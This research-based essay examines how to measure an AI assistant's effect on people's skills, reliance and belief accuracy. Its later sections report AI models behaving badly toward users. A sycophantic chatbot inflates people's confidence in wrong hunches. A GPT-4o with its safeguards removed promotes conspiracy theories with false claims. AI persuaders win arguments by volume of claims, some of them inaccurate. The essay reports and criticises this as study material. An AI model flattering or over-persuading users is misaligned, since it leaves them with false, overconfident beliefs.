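Someone might spot the flaw in the burglary claim during the course and miss it in a meeting a year later, so Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Researchers still haven't settled the matter. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* points out that "context" often means a physical place in memory research but often means how similar the tasks are in cognitive training research.

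Trattner's protocol counts a claim as far transfer if it comes from a different field but people can check it with the same strategy. Such a claim differs greatly on the table's first row, but people could still be doing the same sort of exercise at the same screen. A company that announces far transfer should therefore describe the test it used. The most important tests will resemble situations in which its users are likely to be without the assistant.

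### Choosing the comparison group

The control group in the statistics trial took the course without an assistant and gained three points. Suppose the company had also given that group a textbook of worked problems, and it had gained eight points, the same as B's users. B's advantage would have disappeared, even though its users had learned just as much.

Trattner makes the same point with invented figures for a delayed test. People who practised with or without AI score 70%, and people who did something unrelated score 60%. Practising with AI raised scores by ten percentage points compared with no practice, which is the result an advertisement would probably quote, but made no difference compared with practising without it.

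The right comparison depends on what people would do without the product. A group with no help shows whether the assistant teaches anything. A group with web search shows what changes when people switch from searching to asking a chatbot, which is probably the most useful comparison for adults who look things up at work. A textbook group is a good comparison for a study product, since students already have textbooks. A human tutor is a much higher standard, and an assistant that fell slightly short of it could still be valuable to the many people who can't afford a tutor.

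When two groups score about the same, the trial may have been too small to detect a difference between them. To conclude that an assistant is as good as a textbook, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the real difference is very likely smaller.

### Measuring whether people give up

Two people can score six out of ten for different reasons. One tries every problem and gets four wrong, while the other solves six and leaves the rest blank. If an assistant makes people less willing to struggle with a problem, a test that measures only accuracy won't distinguish this from a loss of knowledge, and the two may need different remedies.

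Liu and colleagues gave people a button for skipping problems and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers could treat a skip as a decision to stop trying. This matters for learning because a person who gives up early also gets less practice at the next problem. The measure isn't perfect, since pay didn't depend on correct answers either, and a sensible person might skip a tedious problem without becoming less willing to persist in general.

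Time spent is a weaker measure of persistence because, as Trattner notes, it doesn't show that people were thinking. Researchers should therefore record it alongside accuracy and signs of effort, such as the number of searches.

### Tests of general reasoning

A test of statistical claims cannot show whether an assistant has changed how people reason about other things. Psychologists have several general tests, which vary in reliability, or how consistent their results are. Researchers can check consistency across a test's questions, versions, graders or occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* points out that a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing, as a bathroom scale can be wrong by the same amount every morning.

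In the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, people consider 25 everyday scenarios. In one, a newspaper reports crimes by offenders whom a parole board released early, and a man demands that the board be fired. People write two questions they would want answered before deciding, then rate the usefulness of questions from a list, so they have to think of good questions as well as recognise them. *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment and real-world outcomes* (Butler, Dwyer and colleagues, 2012) reports a consistency between test items of 0.88 and agreement between graders of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

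People who scored higher also reported fewer mishaps over the previous six months, such as missing a flight or having a cheque bounce. Liu, Frankel and Roohr (2014), in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, caution that this research didn't control for general mental ability, which might explain both the scores and the mishaps.

The standard version of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal has 80 multiple-choice questions and takes up to an hour. People read short passages, some on controversial subjects, and judge which inferences follow, what a statement assumes and how strong an argument is. One study found that the consistency of its five parts ranged from 0.17 to 0.74, so researchers would do better to rely on the total score. The University of Hong Kong's *Critical thinking assessment* recommends the test for measuring change because its two versions should be equally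 difficult. Their difficulty needs checking, since a study of a rival test from California found one version significantly harder than the other. A trial can guard against such a difference by randomly choosing which version each person takes first.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, is much shorter, with three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people are asked when it covered half the lake. Many answer 24 days, but the right answer is 47. With only three questions, one lucky guess raises a person's score by a third of the scale. The puzzles are also famous, so a higher score after six months may only mean that the person has seen the answers.

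Scales of open-minded thinking use self-ratings instead of puzzles. People rate how much they agree that, for example, people should consider evidence against their beliefs. Their answers can change within weeks, but someone who has learned to endorse open-mindedness may still be no better at practising it.

Any of these tests can produce a practice effect, in which people do better the second time because they have seen the test before. In an Irish study that Butler and colleagues describe, 43 students took a six-week online course in critical thinking and 31 did not. Both groups improved on the Halpern test. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the course with the whole gain. One comparison of the two groups' gains showed that the students who took the course improved more, but another showed no significant difference, so the benefit of the course remains uncertain.

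The Halpern test is probably precise enough to detect a modest effect in a large trial. Scores run from 0 to 194, and in one American sample the standard deviation was 20 points. If 0.88 is a fair measure of the test's reliability, the typical error in one person's score is 20 × √(1 − 0.88), or about 7 points. An effect of 0.2 SD is only 4 points, so the test can't show whether a particular user has improved by that much. But chance typically makes the averages of two groups of 400 people each differ by only about 1.4 points, so a 4-point effect would usually be detectable.

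A few months with an assistant may not change how well people think critically in general, which is what the Halpern test measures. If a company finds no effect on that test, its users may still have become much better or worse at judging statistics. A general test works best alongside a test of the skill people practised.

Longer written tasks come closer to real reasoning, but marking them consistently is harder and more expensive. Liu, Frankel and Roohr cite a college test whose hour-long written section had a reliability of only 0.43. They also cite a 1993 estimate that marking ten written answers cost about $30, while multiple-choice questions achieved the same reliability for a cent. AI marking has reduced these problems. Fan cites research in which AI-marked written tests reached the usual standard of reliability with as few as 14 questions. Researchers may still need to write their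 own tasks, because AI models have probably seen the published ones.

### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on the smallest effect that its designers want to detect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power). For an effect of 0.2 SD, the trial needs about 392 people per group.

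That assumes everyone who receives the assistant uses it. If only 40% do, and the others are unaffected, the average effect of offering it, called the intention-to-treat effect, is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08 SD. Detecting this smaller effect requires about 2,450 people per group, because halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed.

People in the control group may also use a similar assistant on their own. If 20% of them do, the groups differ in use by only 20 percentage points, and the effect shrinks to 0.04 SD.

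| Who uses an assistant | Average effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered it, nobody in the control group | 0.20 SD | 392 |
| 40% of those offered it, nobody in the control group | 0.08 SD | 2,450 |
| 40% of those offered it, 20% of the control group | 0.04 SD | 9,800 |

In the second row, researchers can divide 0.08 by 0.4 to get the effect on users, 0.2 SD, provided the offer changed nothing for anyone else.

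Dropouts increase the required sample further. If 80% of people return for the delayed test, a trial that needs 2,450 scores per group must recruit about 3,060 people per group. A baseline test reduces the number needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that existed at the start. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs about 1,250 scores per group instead of 2,450.

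Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD when studying ordinary use. Detecting effects that small requires thousands of students, partly because classmates tend to resemble one another and so provide less independent evidence. Adding more questions also helps. Trattner warns that a trial with only a few claims can't support conclusions about claims in general, however many people judge them.

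In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues found a 0.10 SD difference in skipping, which was not statistically significant. They had about 290 people per group and would have needed nearly 1,600 to detect a difference that small reliably, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect on people's persistence.

### Objections to testing people alone

Critics of these trials can object that the tests are artificial. People rarely do fractions for a researcher in everyday life, and losing a chatbot without warning may annoy them enough to affect their next few answers. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues partly dealt with the surprise by giving the control group a panel of worked solutions and removing that too. Testing people a week later would deal with it better. It is harder to answer the objection that the tasks are unlike real life. Higher scores on the Halpern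 test go with fewer mishaps, but in the Irish sample they accounted for only about 8% of the variation, and people reported the mishaps themselves. Tests that resemble the decisions people face, such as choosing between two treatments after reading a set of documents, deserve more trust than abstract puzzles.

Cheating is a more practical problem, because almost everyone now has access to another AI assistant. Liu and colleagues could only ask their online participants not to use one. The experiment would have understated any harm if people who had grown used to the chatbot secretly opened another during the test, and overstated it if people in the control group cheated more.

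Supervised tests reduce this risk. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares supervised and unsupervised work on a commercial learning platform, using millions of records from before and after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that supervised scores fell while unsupervised scores rose. A company that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving. Supervision costs money, but a trial could supervise a random sample of participants and use their scores to check everyone else's.

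Some critics would accept the scores but deny that they matter, since people may no longer need every skill that an assistant can perform. Companies can partly meet this objection by testing the skills that users say they want to keep. But someone who is happy to stop calculating risks may still need to notice when the assistant's figure is absurd. A trial could test both abilities in the same people by asking them to calculate some risks alone and to find the mistakes in other risk calculations. If people who could no longer calculate risks could still find the mistakes, the loss would matter much less.

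## The view that the person and the tool should be measured together

People who hold this view would let Assistant A's users keep it during the final test. They expect those users to have A, or something better, nearly every time they need to judge a statistic, so a test without it would measure how they cope in a situation they may rarely face. Few adults do long division by hand, and hardly anyone asks accountants to prove they could manage without a spreadsheet. They care about how good people's decisions are with the tool, and a loss of unaided skill matters to them only if it makes those decisions worse.

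### Tools as part of a person's thinking

The philosophical case comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button, and players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant in the player's brain did the turning, most people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that turning the shape with the button does the same job, so it should be called thinking too.

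Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. By this reasoning, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off.

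One objection is that people carry their brains everywhere but can lose a notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also fail at times, such as when people are asleep or drunk. In their view, a tool counts as part of the mind if it is generally there when its owner needs it, and they suggest that a pocket calculator could qualify if people always carried one.

An AI assistant fits this account less well than the notebook. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. An assistant's answers are new to its user, and trusting them automatically is unwise because assistants make mistakes. But these conditions apply to stored beliefs, and an assistant that works through a problem with someone is closer to the button that rotates shapes in Tetris.

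The case for measuring the person and the tool together doesn't depend on whether the tool is part of the person's mind. Even if Otto's notebook isn't part of his mind, his chances of reaching the museum depend on both him and the notebook. And someone who believes the notebook is part of his mind may still want to test the two separately, as doctors do with a patient's memory and eyesight.

### Calculators in schools

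Pocket calculators are the main precedent. The Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (1987) reported that some parents and teachers feared children would never really learn to add or divide. Others thought schools should stop teaching the old methods. In a 1999 publication of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, Anthony Ralston proposed that schools abolish pencil-and-paper arithmetic.

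By then researchers had compared many classes that used calculators with classes that didn't. Hembree (1984) combined the results of 79 such reports in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, and published the findings with Donald Dessart in 1986. When calculators accompanied ordinary lessons, the average student's pencil-and-paper skills improved in every grade except the fourth (ages nine to ten), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills.

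Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) combined 53 later studies and separated the tests that allowed calculators from those that did not.

| Skill | Calculator allowed in the test | No calculator in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Improved at all grades and ability levels | Improved for low-ability students and average high school students; no clear change for the others |
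| Problem solving | Improved at all grades and ability levels | Improved at all grades |

A test without calculators would have missed some of the benefit, which supports measuring the person and the tool together. But the studies don't show that students can lose their arithmetic skills and still do well, because most of them kept those skills and were still having traditional lessons. The English review behind the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* similarly concluded that calculators can improve the arithmetic of pupils aged 9 to 14 if teachers use them thoughtfully, and that primary pupils should not use them every day. According to a passage of the review quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, pupils who also learn mental methods are likely to use calculators less and to use them better.

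There is little evidence on lasting effects. Ellington had too little data to reach a clear result on retention and could not analyse transfer. According to Learning Forward's (2009) summary, the American National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Foundations for Success* (2008) found that calculators had little or no effect on skills over a year or less. The panel also warned that children who never learn to recall multiplication facts instantly will calculate less fluently. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) reports that one longer project in primary schools had no clear overall effect on pupils' later results, although pupils in the project were more likely than others to work things out in their heads.

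A calculator's user has to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI assistant can make that decision and then explain what the result means.

### Joint accuracy and appropriate reliance

Measuring the pair requires scoring the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same kind of task. If the pair scores higher than the person alone, the tool is useful. If the pair also scores higher than the AI alone, the person is contributing something.

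These scores don't show how people treat the assistant's advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so measuring it requires the rate of each. Neither rate is enough alone, because someone could score 100% on correct advice by accepting everything, or 100% on wrong advice by rejecting everything.

Suppose Ravi and Helen each decide whether 100 statistical claims are sound or flawed. Each would get 75 right alone, and their assistant gets 92 right. Each claim has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

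| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 91 of 92 (99%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 92 |
| Helen | 86 of 92 (93%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 92 |

Ravi's joint accuracy is high although he misses seven of the assistant's eight errors. Helen catches six but also overrules six good answers, so she ends up with the same score. For a decision with two options, the general formula is:

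joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

In this formula, p is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, a is the rate at which the person accepts correct advice, and r is the rate at which they reject wrong advice. Suppose the assistant gets only 70% right on an unfamiliar kind of claim. If Helen and Ravi accept and reject advice at the same rates as before, Helen gets 88% right and Ravi gets 73%, slightly worse than he would do alone. A company that had measured only joint accuracy on the original claims would have had no warning of this.

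The rejection rate is hard to measure when the AI is rarely wrong. To estimate a rate of about 75% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 72 wrong answers. If the assistant is wrong 8% of the time, that takes about 900 decisions. Researchers can plant extra errors instead, but people may then become more suspicious than in ordinary use. Trattner recommends varying whether the advice is correct, in tasks where mistakes do no harm, and reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

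### People with AI against AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Against that baseline, pairs tended to show gains when the person was better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. The formula above suggests that the losses occur because a person working with a usually correct assistant has few errors to catch and many right answers they might change to wrong ones.

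The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but an experiment with a later model had a similar result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem.

| | Average score out of 20 |
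|---|---|
| People without AI, from an earlier study | 9.5 |
| People with GPT-4o | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 13.7 |
| What people with GPT-4o thought they had scored | 16.5 |

The pair did much better than unaided people, though the unaided people were a separate sample of 3,543. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. The people in the pairs also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. That difference is too small to help them much in deciding which answers to check again. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

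The published version of the research, from 2025, covers two experiments with about 500 people. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people who used AI overestimated their scores even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and many pasted the question in and accepted the answer.

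The size of the overestimate depends partly on the model. If a newer model had helped people get 19 answers right, the same guess of 16.5 would have been too low, even though nobody had become better at spotting errors. Researchers who want to know whether people can supervise an assistant should therefore look at how users respond to its wrong answers, as well as at users' estimates of their total scores.

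### Testing whether checking skill carries over

Even defenders of joint measurement have reason to care about people's unaided skill at judging claims, since people need it to check the assistant. Trattner designed the protocol discussed earlier to test whether practice with AI builds that skill.

After the baseline test, researchers randomly assign people to one of four activities:

- The AI gives its verdict and explanation before people judge each claim.
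- People see the evidence and commit to a judgement before the AI gives its verdict.
- People practise on similar claims without AI.
- People do something unrelated for the same length of time.

The AI groups then take the immediate test, and everyone takes the delayed one. The main measure is how many new claims people judge correctly. Researchers can also record how much more credible people find true claims than false ones, how sure they are of each answer, and whether they open and compare sources.

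Trattner reads the immediate and delayed results together. If people do clearly better while they have the tool but later do about the same as a comparison group, Trattner calls this "verification on loan". A company could then say that its assistant improves people's judgements while they use it, without claiming that it teaches them to judge better. If the AI group later does worse than people who practised without AI, the help has interfered with learning.

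This is a protocol, and nobody has yet shown that its categories predict how people fare outside a study. The September 2026 revision includes results from 552 American adults who practised on ten health claims, some with AI and some without. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims. Those who had seen the evidence before the AI's verdict did not do detectably better than those who had seen the verdict first. The estimated difference slightly favoured seeing the verdict first, but was too imprecise to show that the two methods were equal.

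In the immediate test, people who had practised with the verdict first judged 89% of claims correctly with the AI and 69% without it. Those who had practised with the evidence first judged 92% correctly with the AI and 64% without it. But the assisted claims always came before the unassisted ones, so tiredness or practice could have affected these gaps. The assistant was also always right, so the study could not test whether people would catch its errors. Finding a mistake in a fluent answer is a different task from judging a claim from evidence. A fuller trial could end by asking people to find the errors in answers from an assistant they had never used.

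### What joint measurement takes for granted

Joint measurement is a good guide to how well people will do in their lives only if they will have the tool. The invented trial of Assistants A and B gives a rough idea of how often they need to have it. A's users scored 88 with the assistant and 46 without it, while B's scored 76 and 58. If those scores are comparable, the two groups have the same average score when the assistant is available half the time. When it is available 90% of the time, A's users average about 84 and B's about 74.

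A defender can therefore concede that assistants sometimes fail and still prefer A. But an average doesn't show how much is at stake when people have to work without one. In one study that Trattner describes, doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced, and a missed growth can matter more than many quick successes. The defender answers that people in such jobs should have a backup and practise without the tool, as they would for any other equipment failure.

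An assistant can also change while remaining available. Clark and Chalmers wondered what Otto would believe if someone tampered with his notebook. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering gave users a different assistant within days, without their asking. Defenders can reasonably reply that companies should repeat the joint test whenever they change the model, which would cost much less than following people for a year.

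The view also works only if people can detect the tool's errors, or if the errors are rare and mild enough to tolerate. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially if they are new to a subject. Because it is a review of negative effects, it can't show how common this is. Defenders correctly point out that, on average, Ravi still makes 17 more correct decisions than he would alone, and that his joint score already includes the errors he misses. But the score counts every error equally, and a wrong answer about a drug dose may do more harm than 17 right answers about cough medicine do good.

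Better design may help people catch more errors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which people evaluated AI advice more critically when they were prompted to reason for themselves or given explanations that were easier to verify. People can also check an AI's work outside the tool, such as by running a program or opening the cited source. A second AI model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

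The view faces its hardest problem when checking the tool requires the skill that people have given up. Daily Excelsior's *Calculators 'a plus' for students after all* reports an example from Jeremy Hodgen, who led the English calculator review. Nobody would work out 4,271.36 × 289.67 in their head, but pupils should know that the answer is about 1.2 million, so that they notice if the calculator shows about 123,000. This takes rounding and a feel for size, which are much easier than the full multiplication. Defenders can say that schools should teach people to check and let them rely on the tool for the rest.

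Relying on a tool and checking its answers works well when checking is much easier than doing the work. Someone can confirm a division by multiplying back, or test a sorting program on a short list without being able to write one. But to tell whether an assistant has misread a medical trial, a person may have to know what a control group is for, notice who dropped out and work out what the result implies, which is most of the work of reading the trial without the assistant.

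## The view that the test is whether beliefs become more accurate

Someone who asks an assistant whether a medical trial shows that a drug works usually wants to know about the drug, not to learn how to read trials. People also ask whether a rumour is true, what a new tax would do and who was at fault in a quarrel. Skill exams do not cover these uses. On this view, a company should find out whether people end up closer to the truth after talking to its assistant, whether their confidence matches the evidence, and whether they change their minds when the evidence changes.

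Someone who learns from an assistant that antibiotics don't cure colds has gained something even if they could never have established it alone, so a test of unaided skill may miss the gain. A joint test would measure whether people answer correctly with the assistant open, but they also act on their beliefs when it isn't, such as when they buy medicine or vote. The invented trial can't show whether Assistant A or Assistant B is better by this standard, because nobody asked the students what they had come to believe about subjects outside the course.

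### How far a belief should move

Bayesian updating is a rule for how far evidence should move a belief. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds should become 3 to 1, or 75%. An assistant that uses this evidence to move them to 95% has over-persuaded them, even if the claim turns out to be true, because 95% is odds of 19 to 1 and would take evidence more than six times as strong. Someone who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should reach only 3 to 4, or about 43%, so two people can reason well from the same evidence and still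 disagree.

When researchers control the evidence, they can test precisely whether an assistant makes people's beliefs more accurate. They might fill one bag with 75% red balls and another with 25%, choose a bag by tossing a coin, draw a red ball from it, and ask people how likely it is that the ball came from the mostly red bag. The right answer is 75%, and the researchers can see whether people give it after discussing the draw with an assistant. Ordinary evidence is harder to use because experts can reasonably disagree about its strength, for example about how strongly a study supports the claim that a drug works.

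An assistant can also mislead someone who follows the rule perfectly. Suppose a person has a hunch and asks for relevant examples, and the assistant supplies three that fit. If the person treats each as evidence of the same strength as before, their confidence goes from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. But if the assistant would have found fitting examples whether or not the hunch was right, the examples are not evidence for it, and the person's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

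*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument mathematically and describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers. Among the 105 people who used a GPT chatbot with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. Other participants saw random examples that fitted the true rule, some of which contradicted their guesses and so could reveal a mistake. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which a perfectly rational user proposes a hunch, receives agreement, proposes a bolder version and gradually comes to hold a false belief. Researchers who measure how users update their beliefs therefore also need to check how the assistant selected its evidence.

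### Scoring confidence and discernment

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that people give as probabilities. For one forecast it is:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. A person who always forecasts 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages 0.21 across all the events. An overconfident person who always forecasts 90% scores 0.01 and 0.81, which averages 0.25, the same as someone who always forecasts 50%.

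If p is how often the events happen and f is the forecast, the long-run average is:

average score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when the forecast matches the frequency. People therefore get their best expected score by giving their honest estimate.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose 140 of 200 claims are true. Someone who says 70% about every claim is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are true. Someone else says 90% about 150 claims, of which 135 are true, and 10% about the other 50, of which 5 are true. Both people are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.09.

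Discernment is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. An assistant can lower belief in false claims without improving discernment. Suppose average belief in false claims falls from 40 to 25 on a 100-point scale, while average belief in true claims falls from 60 to 45. Discernment is still 20 points, because people have become equally more suspicious of both.

A company could make its assistant look better on any of these measures without improving anyone's judgement.

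| Measure | A way to game it |
|---|---|
| Size of the update, given the evidence | Show people only the evidence that suits one conclusion |
| Brier score | Ask easy questions, or have people copy the assistant's forecasts |
| Calibration | Teach people to give the average rate as their answer to everything |
| Discernment | Test people on crude fakes, or on fakes that share an obvious giveaway |
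| Belief in false claims | Make people doubt everything |

Most of these tricks fail if somebody outside the company picks the questions, includes true and false claims of similar difficulty, and gives the same questions to a comparison group.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments on AI and false beliefs are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model. When the topic was the theory, the model had instructions to argue against it and answer the person's reasons. The conversations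 had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes on average.

In the original analysis, conversations about the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points more than unrelated conversations in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. Many psychologists had expected facts to do little, because they thought conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as certainty or feeling unique. Still, only 27% of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still leaned towards believing it.

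In 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The average reduction in belief was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

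The method has worked on other beliefs too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on 1,224 believers in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that it can also work on theories that are still emerging.

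*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out why it works, and most versions worked. But the effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence, according to Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. This is encouraging for anyone who cares about accurate beliefs. It suggests that people were responding to the evidence and not just to the model's politeness, though it doesn't show that they could tell good evidence from bad.

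### Persuasion in the wrong direction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, later recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. The two effects were about the same size, although nearly a quarter of the model's checkable claims for the theories were false.

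In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, people also rated the misleading model more highly than the accurate one. They gave the misleading model 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the accurate one. They also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after using it. The researchers suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading model was agreeing with them while the accurate one was challenging them.

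Accurate arguments had some advantages. They moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for misleading arguments. When another conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but remained about as effective at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A company can therefore make its assistant better at spreading truth than falsehood, but users' reactions are not a reliable sign of whether it has.

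Belief change is even weaker evidence of better thinking when the subject is politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for positions on British policy in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who each prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI could just as easily have argued the opposite positions, so a large shift doesn't by itself show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

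The AI seems to have won largely by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

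Someone persuaded by 37 claims, some of them false, may feel better informed without being any better at judging the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also surveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even a lasting effect wouldn't have proved that people had reasoned well, since false beliefs can last for years.

### Forecasting with a good and a bad assistant

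Forecasts avoid the problem of deciding who is right, because events decide. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people to predict six numbers for the end of the year, including the dollar's value in roubles and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Nobody could look up the answers, and neither could the assistants. The final sample was 991 people, in three groups:

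- One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, such as starting from how often similar things have happened.
- Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore such past rates.
- The control group used an older, weaker model that did not give forecasts.

The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group. The deliberately poor one reduced it by 28%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. This was odd because the poor assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked each assistant directly about sea arrivals, the good one's forecast was 20% too high and the poor one's was 471% too high.

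Much of the result comes from one question, which asked people to predict the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Everyone's errors on it were large, and people with the poor assistant happened to do best. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Six questions are also too few to show how either assistant would affect forecasts in general.

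The poor assistant's users still beat the control group, perhaps because even a biased discussion gave them a rough idea of the right scale, or because they ignored its least plausible numbers. If the trial hadn't included the poor assistant, a company could easily have credited the whole improvement to its careful instructions. The trial had no group that worked without AI. On the main questions, people gave single numbers without saying how sure they were, so the trial measured accuracy but not calibration.

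The way researchers reward forecasters can also distort the scores. If only the best forecaster wins money, people have a reason to exaggerate, because a bold guess is more likely to come first than a sensible one. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore gave their $100 prizes to three people picked at random from the top ten.

### Real and fake news over four weeks

Correcting a person's false belief doesn't necessarily help them recognise the next falsehood. Rani and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested this with news pictures and headlines, some real and some made by AI. Participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed data from the 67 who finished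 the study and passed the attention checks.

| Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|
| During the conversations, compared with just before them | Up 21 percentage points on average |
| Alone, just after the conversations, week 4 compared with week 0 | Down 15.3 points |
| Alone, before the day's conversations, week 4 compared with week 0 | Down 6.8 points, not statistically significant |

The chatbot was good at correcting beliefs about the items it discussed. But people's scores before each day's conversations are the better measure of lasting skill, and they show no improvement. The true change could plausibly have been between a 15-point loss and a 2-point gain. The decline was clearer in the scores taken straight after people used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still waiting for it to tell them the answer.

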